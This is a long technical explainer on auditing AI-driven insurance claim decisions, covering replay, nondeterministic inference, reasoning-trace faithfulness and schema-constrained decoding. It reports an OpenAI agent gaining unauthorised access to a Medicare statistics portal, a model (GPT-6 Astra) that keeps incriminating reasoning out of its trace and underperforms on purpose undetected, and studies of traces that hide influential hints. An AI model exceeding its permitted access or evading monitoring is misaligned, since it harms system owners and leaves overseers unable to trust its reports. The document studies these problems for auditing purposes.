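In a second case, the receiving side apparently did not notice the event in its own records. On 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses government emails and text messages to reconstruct what followed.

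OpenAI's security team had documented the access by 12 August, after a retrospective review of billions of agent runs. It emailed Services Australia, which operates the portal, on 10 September. The agency's security staff first saw the email the next day and confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September. They then went through their own logs to check that the agent had done only what OpenAI described.

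The government did not know about the access for twelve weeks. OpenAI's Jason Kwon later agreed that the access might have stayed undiscovered without the email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said an investigation would also examine why government systems had failed to detect it (Cyprus Mail, *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal*, 2026).

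An independent record is therefore of little use for detection if nobody reads it or knows what to compare it with. Services Australia had no list of the OpenAI agent's actions to match against its logs until OpenAI sent one. Signed receipts would probably not have helped either, because a service can only issue receipts for requests it recognises as requests, and the agent had made the server carry out instructions through a public reporting page.

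## Re-running a decision and reading the model's stated reasons

Suppose the vendor's log and the model provider's copy both show that the model changed 1,480 euros to 1,840. The insurer will ask why, partly because the answer affects whether the vendor should have foreseen the error. The vendor can run the letter through the model again or produce the explanation the model wrote at the time, but both are weaker evidence than they seem.

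### Two kinds of replay

Engineers use "replay" for two procedures. In one, the auditor feeds the model's stored output back through the harness's ordinary code without calling the model. The same version of that code should handle the same output the same way every time, so the auditor can test whether a conversion step caused the wrong amount. This method depends on what the harness saved. As Nian and colleagues point out, reconstruction cannot add fields that nobody captured or retroactively give integrity to an unprotected log.

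The other procedure is to send the same letter and prompt to the model again. The new output is evidence of how the model tends to handle the letter, but only indirect evidence of what it did in March. An auditor who re-runs an agent should supply the stored results of its earlier tool calls rather than let it repeat them, because the live database may have changed since then and a live call to `pay_claim` could pay the traveller twice.

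### Why the same prompt can give different text

The temperature setting controls how randomly the software chooses each token. At zero, the software always takes the most probable token, so the same prompt should give the same text, but in practice it often doesn't. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, describes a test in which researchers sent "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to the open model Qwen3-235B 1,000 times at temperature zero. They got 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

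The variation starts with rounding. Computers store a model's numbers with limited precision, so adding them in a different order can change the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes to 0, because 0.1 + 10²⁰ is rounded to 10²⁰, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes to 0.1.

Re-running a request can give a different answer because the server handles it together with a varying number of requests from other users. The server's kernels, the small programs that do the arithmetic, split up their sums differently depending on how many requests there are, which may slightly change the probabilities the model computes. If two tokens are nearly tied, the difference can decide which one ranks first, and every later token depends on that choice. A common explanation was that the many cores of a graphics processor (GPU) may finish their work in a different order each time. Thinking Machines Lab found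 that this does not cause the differences when a typical language model generates text, because an identical batch of requests gives identical results.

Other customers' traffic could therefore have affected how the model read the traveller's letter. Such small differences probably wouldn't change how it read a clearly printed 1,480, since the right token should be far more likely than the alternatives, but they might change how it read a smudged digit.

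### Deterministic inference and its cost

Thinking Machines Lab made inference (running a trained model) deterministic by rewriting the kernels so that batch size no longer affects the order of additions. All 1,000 Feynman texts were then identical. In a speed test with a smaller model, 1,000 short outputs took 42 seconds instead of 26. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) describes this as a 61.5% loss of throughput, but the test took 61.5% more time, which means about 38% less throughput. The same paper puts the overhead at about 34% after the developers of SGLang, an open-source inference engine, integrated the kernels.

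Other groups have measured larger slowdowns. *CoRun* (2026) reports that such kernels raised latency from 19.4 to 88.4 milliseconds. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that a single request that needs determinism can cut throughput by 56% for every request in its batch. This may be why operators mostly limit deterministic inference to debugging and verification. Both papers propose scheduling methods with less overhead. *BlockLock* (2026) keeps the standard kernels and fixes the batch size and shape only for the request that someone may need to reproduce. An insurer could reserve such a method for large claims.

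Batch size is only one source of variation. Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, tested whether popular engines produce identical logits, the raw scores from which the software picks each token. The batch-invariant mode of vLLM, another open-source engine, passed every test with the model Llama 3.1 8B. With Gemma 3 4B, one of the two configurations matched in only 193 of 296 comparisons when the batch varied. Neither configuration matched in any of 90 comparisons when the engine split the prompt into different pieces. Many of these mismatches would leave the text unchanged, because a tiny difference in scores changes the chosen token only when the top scores are nearly tied. The group's own engine passed all 5,488 comparisons across seven models but ran more slowly than the ordinary modes.

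Exact reproduction would give the insurer another way to check the log. If the vendor had changed the model's output in the log from 1840 to 1480, someone else could run the same configuration and get 1840. But reproducing an output would not mean the reading was correct. Qin and colleagues note that a deterministic system can produce outputs that differ from what the model should compute, and a model that works as intended can misread a letter the same way every time.

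### What has to stay fixed

A re-run is informative only to the extent that it uses the original configuration. The event records described earlier should identify most of that configuration, but the provider of a hosted model controls several parts of it.

| What to pin | What can change it | Who controls it with a hosted model |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | A silent update or retirement | Provider |
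| Complete input, including retrieved documents and the scan | An edited template or a new scan | Insurer or vendor |
| Temperature, other sampling settings and random seed | A changed default | Vendor, if the provider accepts the settings |
| Reasoning effort and output limit | A changed default | Usually the vendor |
| Inference engine, number format and type of GPU | An upgrade | Provider |
| Batching and reuse of cached computations | Other customers' traffic | Provider |

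Some of these controls are unavailable even to a careful vendor. Claude Opus 5 rejects any request that sets the temperature, as *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) notes, so nobody outside Anthropic can re-run it at zero. *Think Fast* (2026) had to use substitutes for GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 because OpenAI no longer offers the originals to the public. A substitute might be good enough for a chart of progress over time, but its reading of the traveller's letter would be poor evidence of what the original model did. The insurer's contract should therefore require the vendor to keep the model available for as long as customers can bring claims, or at least to give notice before retiring it, so that the insurer can run tests on disputed letters in time.

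### What fifty re-runs can establish

Because a single re-run may differ from the original by chance, an auditor should do many. Suppose the model gives the wrong amount, 1,840, in 7 of 50 runs on the traveller's letter and 1,480 in the rest. The observed error rate is 14%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 7% to 26% (by Wilson's method, which suits small samples). With 70 wrong amounts in 500 runs, the interval would narrow to 11% to 17%.

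This would make it quite believable that the model caused the error, and would weaken any vendor claim that the misreading was a freak event. It could not prove that the model wrote 1,840 on the day. The insurer needs the stored output to prove that. If none of 50 runs gave the wrong amount, the true error rate could still be as high as about 6%. The auditor would then have some reason to look harder at the scan and the later steps, but not enough to clear the model.

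These intervals assume that the runs are independent and use the original settings, so a model that ran at a temperature of 0.7 in March should run at 0.7 again. Runs at temperature zero need particular care, because 50 requests sent to a quiet server at night may share a batch size and give the same text for that reason alone. Spreading them over normal working hours would help.

### What reasoning traces leave out

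Many harnesses ask for a `reason` field beside the amount, which here might contain "total stated by the claimant". Reasoning models also write a longer text before the answer, known as a reasoning trace or chain of thought. The model generates both the same way it generates the amount. If the `reason` field comes after the amount in the JSON, it cannot have influenced the amount, which was already written. A trace comes first and can influence the answer, but it may omit other things that influenced it too. Asking the model months later why it wrote 1,840 is even less reliable, because it has no memory of the original call and can only compose a plausible account from whatever the auditor supplies.

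Researchers can measure such omissions by planting a factor and checking whether the trace mentions it. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave 12 open-weight reasoning models 498 multiple-choice questions, first without a hint and then with hints that pointed to a wrong answer. He counted a hint as influential if the model switched to the answer it suggested, which happened 10,276 times with the five kinds of hint that added text. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged that 69.7% of the traces in these cases acknowledged relying on the hint. The rate ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% between models and also varied with the kind of hint.

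| Hint | Traces that acknowledged it |
|---|---|
| The model supposedly gave this answer before | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% |
| The question's metadata contain this answer | 69.9% |
| The automated grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone obtained this answer without authorisation | 79.4% |

The exact rates are uncertain. A second classifier, which combined keywords with a panel of three models, found acknowledgments in 82.6% of cases. For one of the tested models, the two methods gave 68.3% and 98.9%. Young did not check either method against human labels. He also ran each question only once per condition, at temperature zero, so a few of the switches may have been due to chance. Even so, both methods found hundreds of traces that omitted an influence.

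A keyword search found references to the hint in about 87.5% of traces but only 28.6% of final answers. For OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and zero. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports a similar pattern in 10,506 answers influenced by a hint. The reference appeared only in the trace in 55.4% of cases, and in neither the trace nor the answer in 11.8%. A vendor that logs only the answer and its `reason` field would therefore lose most of what the trace might have revealed.

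*Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026), whose title summarizes the result, describes a more direct test. The researchers inserted a made-up reason into the model's reasoning trace, for example that it should leave out Einstein because pseudo-scientific groups had co-opted his name. They then checked whether the model would disclose that reason for the omission.

Some relevant computation may never appear as text. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports that adding meaningless filler tokens before the answer raised Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy from 45.8% to 57.0% on one task and from 71.8% to 81.8% on another. The model evidently used the extra steps for computation that a reader would not see in the text.

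*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) reasonably objects to treating every omitted hint as a false explanation. It argues that a trace can be faithful without mentioning the hint, and that a trace may mention a hint that had no effect. Its experiments used small models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, so the results may not carry over to the reasoning models in Young's study. The objection gives less support for using traces as evidence in a dispute, because an auditor cannot tell whether a particular factor mattered from a trace that omits it.

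### OpenAI's findings on GPT-6 Astra

Traces can also become less informative from one model to the next. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, reports that Astra is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning that observers are less able to detect misbehaviour from its trace. The model card, quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, calls the decrease "substantial". OpenAI found that Astra has more control over its own trace and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. In some tests, the model underperformed on purpose without being caught.

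These findings come largely from tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to evade monitoring. OpenAI also reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to violate safety and security restrictions, and that it found no sign of reasoning hidden inside ordinary-looking text. It concludes that auditors need techniques beyond reading the trace. Fortune (2026) reports that Astra uses "looped" Transformers, a design that several safety experts fear could eventually make reasoning unreadable. They did not claim that the design had necessarily made Astra's reasoning harder to monitor.

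OpenAI's results concern attempts to evade a monitor, so they do not show how well Astra would explain a claims error such as a misread digit. If the vendor relies on its traces, the results are a reason to test them again after each model upgrade.

### Changing one input

A better way to find out whether a factor influenced a decision is to change only that factor and re-run the decision. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) used this method to test seven models on hiring, loan and university admissions decisions. One test varied a single sentence about the applicant's religion in 2,500 loan applications. Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. When the decision changed, only 12.4% of the model's responses cited religion. In one pair, its responses described the same debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable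 concern in one version and as outweighed by creditworthiness in the other.

The statistical test counts only the pairs in which the decision changed. Chance should produce about equal numbers of changes in each direction, so a clear surplus in one direction suggests that the altered sentence influenced the decisions. For religion, the surplus was about 93 decisions. The method is limited because a language model wrote the variations and sometimes produced unlikely combinations. An average over 2,500 applications also cannot establish that religion decided any particular one.

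For the travel claim, an auditor can run the experiment on the disputed letter. Suppose the letter also mentions flight 1840, and the auditor suspects that the model picked up the flight number. The auditor replaces it with another number and runs each version 50 times. If the original gives the wrong amount seven times and the altered letter never does, the flight number is probably the cause. If the number made no difference, a seven-to-zero split in either direction would occur in only about one in 80 such experiments. *Thought Branches* (2025) applies a related method to traces, restarting the model at different points to find where a hint begins to shift its answers.

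Such experiments need access to the model, which the insurer may not have. A quoted source passage, like those in the field-level log entries described earlier, is much easier to use, and a later section covers ways to check it automatically. The passage is useful even if it did not drive the output. If it reads "I am claiming 1,480 euros", the handler can see that an output of 1,840 is wrong without knowing how the model arrived at it.

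## How schema validation and constrained decoding work

A quotation from the letter helps the handler only if the model supplies one for every claim. The insurer can require it in the schema, along with the amount, the currency and a decision code. In JSON Schema, a widely used language for such descriptions, the schema might be:

```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "source_quote": {"type": "string"},
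    "amount": {"type": "number", "minimum": 0, "maximum": 5000},
    "currency": {"enum": ["EUR", "GBP", "CHF"]},
    "decision": {"enum": ["pay", "refer", "reject"]}
  },
  "required": ["source_quote", "amount", "currency", "decision"],
  "additionalProperties": false
}
```

Here `enum` lists the permitted values, `required` names the fields that must appear, and the last line forbids any others. This output fails:

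```json
{"source_quote": "I am claiming 1,480 euros", "amount": "1,480 euros",
 "currency": "EUR", "decision": "pay"}
```

This one passes:

```json
{"source_quote": "I am claiming 1,480 euros", "amount": 1840,
 "currency": "EUR", "decision": "pay"}
```

The first output fails because its amount is text and the schema requires a number. The second meets every rule in the schema, although its amount contradicts the quotation beside it. The next section covers checks that would compare the amount with the quotation.

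JSON Schema attaches no meaning to the order of fields, but the order can affect what a model writes. If a schema has fields for a quotation and an amount, the quotation can influence the amount only if the model writes the quotation first. OpenAI's models follow the order in the schema, according to its developer guide, *Structured outputs*. Anthropic's *Structured outputs* describes the same rule, except that required fields come before optional ones.

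### Checking the output after generation

The simpler way to enforce a schema is to let the model write freely and then check the result:

1. The harness parses the output as JSON. This fails if, for example, a bracket is missing.
2. A validator compares the parsed data with the schema and lists every rule that the output breaks.
3. If either step fails, the harness asks the model again. After a fixed number of attempts it gives up and passes the claim to a person.

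Retrying works well when failures are random. In *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs*, Chavan (2026) tested five models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 14 tasks. Without enforcement, the two weakest models produced valid output on 11 of the 14. If each attempt had the same independent chance of success, three attempts would be enough to get valid output 99% of the time.

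Chavan found that the same failures recurred across temperatures and repeated samples. Two models wrote a price as text, such as "$4.98", where the schema required a number. Resending the same request would probably produce the same mistake, so it is better to include the validator's error message in the next prompt.

### Blocking invalid tokens during generation

Constrained decoding means generating text while blocking every token that would break the schema. Before generation starts, the software compiles the schema into rules it can apply token by token. The open-source tool Outlines produces a finite-state machine, which has a fixed list of states and permitted moves between them. Other tools produce a context-free grammar, whose rules can refer to themselves and so can describe brackets nested to any depth.

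During generation, a parser keeps track of how far the output has got. *Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning*, a 2023 paper of that name, describes how the parser takes the unfinished output and returns the tokens that may come next. The software then sets the probability of every other token to zero and rescales the rest:

`p'(t) = p(t)·m(t) / Σ_u p(u)·m(u)`

Here `p(t)` is the model's probability for token `t`, and `m(t)` is the mask, which is 1 for a permitted token and 0 for a blocked one. The sum runs over all tokens `u`. Suppose the output has reached `"amount":` and the model gives three possible next tokens all of the probability:

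| Next token | p(t) | m(t) | p'(t) |
|---|---|---|---|
| `"` (starts a text value) | 0.60 | 0 | 0 |
| `148` | 0.30 | 1 | 0.75 |
| `184` | 0.10 | 1 | 0.25 |

The probabilities of the permitted tokens add up to 0.40, so the software divides each one by 0.40. The amount can no longer be text, but the correct start, `148`, is still three times as likely as the wrong one, because the mask contains no information about the letter.

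Compilation is the harder part, because tokens do not match the units of JSON. One token may contain a closing quotation mark and a comma, while a currency code may take two tokens. The software must work out which tokens from a vocabulary of perhaps 100,000 are permitted at each point. *Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding* (2025) says this preparation makes earlier algorithms impractical when the grammar changes often. An insurer that uses one schema for every claim can compile it once and reuse the result.

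### Why masking distorts the model's choices

The mask checks only whether a token could still lead to a valid output, not how likely that is. *Grammar-Aligned Decoding* (Park, Wang and colleagues, 2024) showed that this can shift the distribution of outputs far from the one that results from generating without a mask and discarding invalid outputs.

Suppose the insurer had left `refer` out of its decision codes. Without the mask, the model would respond to an unclear letter with "refer" 60% of the time, "pay" 35% and "reject" 5%. Suppose also that "refer" and "reject" both begin with the token `re`. The mask allows `re` because "reject" is valid, but it then blocks `fer`, so the model can only continue with `ject`.

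| Decision | Model alone | Invalid outputs discarded | Masking at each step |
|---|---|---|---|
| refer | 60% | – | – |
| pay | 35% | 87.5% | 35% |
| reject | 5% | 12.5% | 65% |

Masking would therefore reject 65% of such claims, although the model alone would reject only 5%. To avoid the distortion, the software would have to use different weights:

`q(t) = p(t)·c(t) / Σ_u p(u)·c(u)`

Here `c(t)` is the probability that the model would produce a valid output if it continued without constraints after `t`. For `re` it is 0.05/0.65, or about 0.08, and for `pay` it is 1. Masking in effect treats 0.08 as 1. Computing `c(t)` exactly is impractical because it depends on every possible continuation.

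Park and colleagues demonstrated the effect with Mixtral-8x7B, an open model. When they asked it for a string of zeros and ones that ended in 1, it produced one about 90% of the time. They then imposed a grammar that allowed only 00000 or any five-digit string starting with 1. With masking, only 30% of the strings ended in 1. Whenever the model began with 0, the mask forced it to finish 00000.

Validation with retries does not cause this distortion if the harness resends the same request, sampling a new output at random each time, until one passes. This would take 2.5 attempts on average in the `refer` example, but could take thousands for a strict schema that the model rarely meets unaided.

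### Corrections proposed since 2024

Park and colleagues proposed a compromise called ASAp. After each output, it calculates how much probability led to invalid continuations and lowers the weights along that path, so later outputs come closer to the right distribution. It cannot improve on masking for the first output, and an insurer needs only one output for each letter. *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) reports that ASAp can need thousands of outputs to start converging. *Approximately Aligned Decoding* (2024) attributes this slowness to ASAp having to encounter each error before it can exclude it, as in sampling without replacement. *Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling* (2025) also records invalid paths, but keeps the distribution exact by discarding invalid outputs instead of masking tokens.

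A newer approach estimates `c(t)` in advance. In *The Parser Already Knows*, Özgü, Wu and colleagues (2026) had a model write 1,000 unconstrained outputs for each grammar. They then trained a small predictor to estimate, from the parser's current position and the next token, whether an output would end up valid. Training takes at most five minutes per grammar.

They measured the gap between each method's distribution and the ideal one on 14 grammars for logical formulas. With the simpler of their two full predictors, the average gap was less than a quarter of that under plain masking. Generation took 2.52 seconds per output, compared with 2.97 for masking and 16.62 for ASAp. ASAp, which they limited to 100 outputs per grammar, did worse than plain masking on 11 of the 14 grammars.

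The predictor also came closer than masking on three of four database queries. The tests used one model and did not include JSON, so they don't show how much the method would help with claims. *GrammarRL* (2026) instead trains the model itself with the mask applied.

The insurer can avoid most of the distortion more easily by describing the format in the prompt, even when the software enforces it. If the model would then produce a valid output almost every time without masking, `c(t)` is close to 1 for all the likely tokens and masking changes very little. The schema should also have a valid value for every likely outcome, including `refer` for unclear letters and a null amount for letters that state none. OpenAI warns that a model may invent values when the input has nothing to do with the schema, because it always tries to fill in the fields.

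### Which schemas the tools support

JSON Schema has many more keywords than the travel claim needs, and no tool can necessarily enforce all of them. Geng, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *JSONSchemaBench*, collected 9,558 real schemas from GitHub, software configuration files and other sources. They tested four open-source tools (Guidance, Outlines, Llamacpp and XGrammar) and the services of OpenAI and Google. They distinguish three kinds of coverage:

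- Declared coverage: the tool accepts the schema without an error.
- Empirical coverage: the outputs in the experiment also match the schema.
- True coverage: the tool permits every valid output and blocks every invalid one.

True coverage is very hard to measure because a schema can have infinitely many valid outputs, but it is the only one of the three measures that would reveal an overly strict tool. If a tool allowed only whole numbers for the amount, all its outputs would match the schema, but it could never produce a valid amount such as 1,480.50.

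Guidance had the highest empirical coverage on six of the eight datasets, and Llamacpp on the other two. The best tool supported about twice as many schemas as the worst. The two commercial services came last on all but one dataset, but when they accepted a schema, their output nearly always matched it. Geng and colleagues attribute this to a cautious choice of which schema features to support. Outlines often timed out. It could take between 40 seconds and 10 minutes on schemas with lists of permitted values or limits on array length.

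The study is from January 2025, and the products have changed since then. According to Google's November 2025 post *Improving Structured Outputs in the Gemini API*, all actively supported Gemini models now accept JSON Schema. Geng and colleagues also generated only one output per schema in their empirical test, so a tool could pass by luck, particularly if the model would have followed the schema anyway.

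### What enforcement costs in time

Geng and colleagues also timed the tools with an 8-billion-parameter model. These are the median results for the simpler GitHub schemas:

| Tool | Compilation | Time per token |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 15.8 ms |
| Guidance | Under 0.01 s | 7.4 ms |
| Llamacpp | 0.05 s | 27.2 ms |
| Outlines | 3.71 s | 39.8 ms |

Guidance was faster than the model alone because it skips steps that have only one possible result. For example, `"source_quote":` is the only text the schema allows after the opening bracket of a claim, so the software can insert it without running the model.

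Chavan's measurements from September 2026 show a similar contrast between tools. XGrammar compiled each schema in 4 to 8 milliseconds. It slowed generation by 1.6% to 3.7% on four of the five models and appeared to speed it up on the fifth, probably through random variation. Outlines took an average of 2.0 to 4.9 seconds to compile each schema, depending on the model, and 19.5 seconds in the worst case. It slowed generation by 9% to 13% on four models.

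With either tool, all five models produced valid output on all 14 tasks. The test was small, with one run per task, and Chavan designed the tasks himself. XGrammar compiled schemas much faster than the 0.11 to 0.30 seconds that Geng and colleagues measured, but the two studies used different schemas and set-ups, so the difference does not show how much the tool has improved. For an insurer with a single schema, even a 19.5-second delay would hardly matter if it happened once, before the day's first claim.

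### What the providers guarantee

Constrained decoding needs access to the probabilities of all possible next tokens. The 2023 paper on grammar-constrained decoding therefore ruled it out for hosted services such as OpenAI's. The providers have since built it into their own systems. OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API*, the launch post from 2024, attaches two conditions to its guarantee, which are that the model does not refuse and that nothing interrupts the response. Similar exceptions still apply at both OpenAI and Anthropic:

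| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Separate `refusal` field; output may not match the schema | `stop_reason` is "refusal"; output may not match |
| Output reaches the length limit | Response marked incomplete | `stop_reason` is "max_tokens" |
| Minimum and maximum | Supported, except in fine-tuned models | Not enforced during generation |
| Permitted values | No invalid values | Capitalisation may differ |

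Google says its outputs follow the supplied schema, and AWS offers schema enforcement on Bedrock for both answers and tool calls.

Some of these exceptions could mislead an auditor. When Claude, Anthropic's model, refuses a request, the response still has HTTP status 200, the code for success, so a harness that logged only the status would record the refusal as a completed call. Changes in capitalisation can also affect searches of the log, because a count of `refer` may miss `Refer`. Anthropic recommends ignoring case when comparing such values. It also notes that the change typically affects a word after a space, so short codes without spaces are safer.

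The 5,000-euro limit is a more serious problem. Most of Anthropic's helper libraries remove `minimum` and `maximum` from the schema before sending it and add them to the field's description as a hint. Some then check the response against the original schema. If the vendor's software used a helper that skips this check, 18,400 euros could pass as valid. The harness should therefore run its own validator even when the provider enforces the schema.

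Long or repetitive output is another risk. Willison's *OpenAI structured outputs* quotes Ted Sanders of OpenAI as saying that failures under these modes are rarer but more catastrophic. A malfunctioning model can get stuck repeating technically valid text until it reaches the length limit. The harness should treat any cut-off output as a failure, even if a repair tool could close the brackets and make it parse.

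### What a schema adds to the log

Free text such as "payment of the claimed sum seems appropriate" is hard to compare with a bank record. With a schema, an auditor can match the `amount` field of every output against the payment order, or list all claims where the currency differs from the one in the policy. Fixed decision codes let an auditor count how often the model proposed `refer` and check whether that changed after an upgrade. The model still chooses the codes, so a code for the reason behind a decision has the same weakness as the written explanations in the previous section.

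A schema also works as a contract between the insurer and the vendor, as long as each record identifies the version in force. If the insurer adds `refer` in April, an auditor who sees no referrals in the March records needs to know that the model did not have that option yet. The log should hold the schema's version and hash, and a copy of the schema should stay available as long as the log does.

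A vendor that uses a hosted model needs to keep the schema both as its engineers wrote it and as the library sent it, since the two can differ. Anthropic also adds its own format instructions to the prompt, so even a complete log of what the harness sends is missing part of the text the model received.

Finally, a failed check is a definite event that the harness can record:

```json
{
  "correlation_id": "claim-7731-a",
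  "event": "schema_check",
  "attempt": 1,
  "schema": "claim-output v7",
  "result": "fail",
  "errors": [{"field": "amount", "expected": "number", "found": "string"}],
  "action": "retry"
}
```

*The Constraint Tax* (Ray, 2026) uses a similar approach in experiments on small models. Each test record includes the prompt, the schema, the raw output, the parsing result and the result of a separate check on the answer. Ray then sorts failures by type, including invalid JSON, a broken schema rule and a wrong answer in valid form. Retries can fix invalid JSON, but a wrong answer that passes the schema doesn't trigger a retry.

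### Evidence lost through silent repairs and retries

Many harnesses retry without saving the output that failed, as SWE-agent did in the tests described earlier. Suppose the model's first answer to the traveller's letter was the invalid one above, with the amount "1,480 euros", and the harness discarded it, asked again and received 1840. The log would contain only the second answer, which is valid but has the wrong amount. A reviewer would probably conclude that the model had misread the letter, even though its first answer had the right amount.

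The discarded output would have shown that the model got the figure right the first time and that the vendor's software threw it away because of its format, which could change who pays the 360 euros. Silent repair also loses evidence, so the harness should log each repair as a separate step after the raw output.

Constrained decoding leaves less to log, because the mask blocks invalid output before the model generates it. In the `refer` example, the log would show a valid `reject` but not that the model would usually have written something else. A vendor that runs its own model could record how much probability the mask removed at each step. After `re`, the mask would have removed 92%, which is high enough to send the claim to a person. With a hosted model, the insurer can get some of the same protection by rerunning a sample of letters without the constraint and comparing the decisions.

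## Wrong values in valid output, and the checks that catch them

A wrong amount that passes schema validation triggers no retry, so the insurer must separately measure how often valid output contains wrong values. It also needs checks that compare the output's values with other evidence.

### How often valid output is wrong

*The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) gave 21 models a source text, a question and a JSON schema, and compared each value in the output with a reference answer. The source texts were Wikipedia passages in 5,000 records, text extracted from PDF pages in 209, and meeting transcripts in 115. Overall, GPT-5.4's output matched the schema on 99.3% of records, but only 79.8% of its values were exactly right. Excluding meetings, it got every value right in 46.9% of records. No model got every value right in more than 0.9% of the meeting records.

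Whole records score so much lower because one wrong value makes the whole record wrong. If each value had an independent 80% chance of being right, a record with three values would be entirely right only 51% of the time. *From Unstructured Recall to Schema-Grounded Memory* (2026) reports a similar pattern for insurance claims, with high scores for single fields and a larger gap for whole claims.

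The best value accuracy was 83.0% on the Wikipedia passages, 67.2% on the PDF pages and 23.7% on the meetings, each from a different model. All the models received text, so their ability to read images or recognise speech did not affect the scores. In one meeting, the speakers discussed a product for people aged "15 to 35 years", but a model returned "25 to 35", which, like 1840, looks like an ordinary value.

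The strict scoring marked "United States" wrong where the reference answer was "American", and marked correct list items wrong if they were out of order. Singh and colleagues also switched off the models' reasoning where they could, and they estimate that about 3% of the reference answers for the Wikipedia passages contain errors. They have a commercial interest because they are affiliated with Interfaze, whose own model came sixth in the overall ranking. A model would probably do much better than 80% on one clearly stated amount in a short letter. Even so, a vendor that reported only the 99.3% would leave out most of the errors.

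In Chavan's tests of small models, constrained decoding raised validity from as low as 78.6% to 100%, but some valid outputs had wrong or missing content. One task required a web search and an email. Llama-3.2-1B produced both calls with every parameter present and received full marks, but the body of the email read "1. 2. 3. 4. 5." Qwen3-0.6B left out the email, and its output was still valid because the schema required only one call. Content did improve elsewhere. The Llama model's content accuracy rose from 77.1% to 98.6% with constrained decoding, and two other models got a receipt right once they had to write its prices as numbers.

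Enforcing a schema may add nothing when the output is already valid. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, tested three models on a public benchmark of tool calls. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B produced valid calls every time without enforcement, and enforcing the schema left their shares of correct calls unchanged at 55.5% and 54.5%. For Qwen3-8B, enforcement raised validity from 84.5% to 100% and correct calls from 52.0% to 57.5%. Verma thinks the extra calls probably already had the right content but were badly formatted. In a separate test on requests that needed no tool, Mistral-7B correctly made no call only 46% of the time. A claims system with that weakness might propose a payment in response to a letter that only complained about a delay.

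### Whether constraints make answers worse

Accuracy can also fall when software enforces a schema. Ray asked Qwen2.5-1.5B to turn 200 meeting requests into calendar entries. All the outputs were valid with or without enforcement, but 91.5% were correct without it and 48.0% with it. Nearly all the errors under enforcement were wrong durations, such as 180 minutes for a 30-minute meeting. Another small model, SmolLM2, was more accurate with enforcement in Ray's main test, because so much of its output without enforcement was unusable. Ray tested only models with up to 3 billion parameters, on artificial tasks.

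Researchers disagree about whether such losses come from asking for JSON or from enforcing it. Verma separated the two using 200 school mathematics problems and found that most of the cost came from enforcement:

| Model | Free text | JSON requested | JSON enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 90.9% | 95.1% | 93.9% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 73.8% | 79.5% | 75.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.9% | 80.5% | 55.2% |

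*The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) reached the opposite conclusion after testing six open-weight models on three reasoning tasks in four formats. Requesting or enforcing a format made a significant difference in 39 of the 72 combinations, and in 36 of those the request alone was enough.

The two studies' results are closer than their conclusions suggest. Both tested Qwen3-8B and found its accuracy only one or two percentage points lower with enforcement than with the request. They differ on the effect of the request, which raised accuracy by 4.2 points in Verma's test and lowered it by an average of 6.6 points in the tests by Lee and colleagues. Verma's case against enforcement depends heavily on results from Llama-3.1-8B, which Lee and colleagues did not test.

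Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, argue that many earlier comparisons were unfair because the prompt or the expected format changed along with the constraint. They prove that, with the prompt and the reasoning held fixed, masking cannot make the right answer less likely as long as the schema permits it:

`P_c(y*) = P(y*) / (Z_1 · Z_2 · … · Z_T)`

Here `P(y*)` is the probability of the right answer without the mask, and `P_c(y*)` is the probability with it. `Z_t` is the total probability of the tokens that the mask allows at step `t` on the way to that answer. No `Z_t` can exceed 1, so the division never lowers the probability. In their experiments with open-weight models, constrained output generally did at least as well as unconstrained output.

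The proof only compares masking with a single unconstrained attempt, and it counts an invalid output as wrong. In the earlier example without a `refer` code, masking left "pay" at 35%, which is consistent with the proof, but retrying until the output was valid would have raised it to 87.5%. The proof also establishes nothing definite about schemas that make the model reason inside a JSON field. Nguyen and colleagues themselves found that models often did worse when reasoning that way than when they reasoned freely and formatted the answer afterwards.

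Ray's calendar result is hard to reconcile with the proof, because a mask should have little to block if the model's own output is already valid. The decoding software may have required a field order or spacing that the model would not otherwise have used, even though JSON Schema ignores both. Ray's experiments do not isolate the cause.

Enforcing the schema probably does little harm to accuracy when a model reads claims letters. When Singh and colleagues had providers enforce the schema for three models on the meeting transcripts, value accuracy changed by between −0.7 and +3.3 percentage points. Lee and colleagues found almost no loss from JSON in three newer commercial models, and they expect simple extraction to suffer less than reasoning. But Llama-3.1-8B had a 25-point drop, so the vendor should test its own model with and without enforcement, on letters whose amounts the vendor already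 knows.

### How a schema can cause errors

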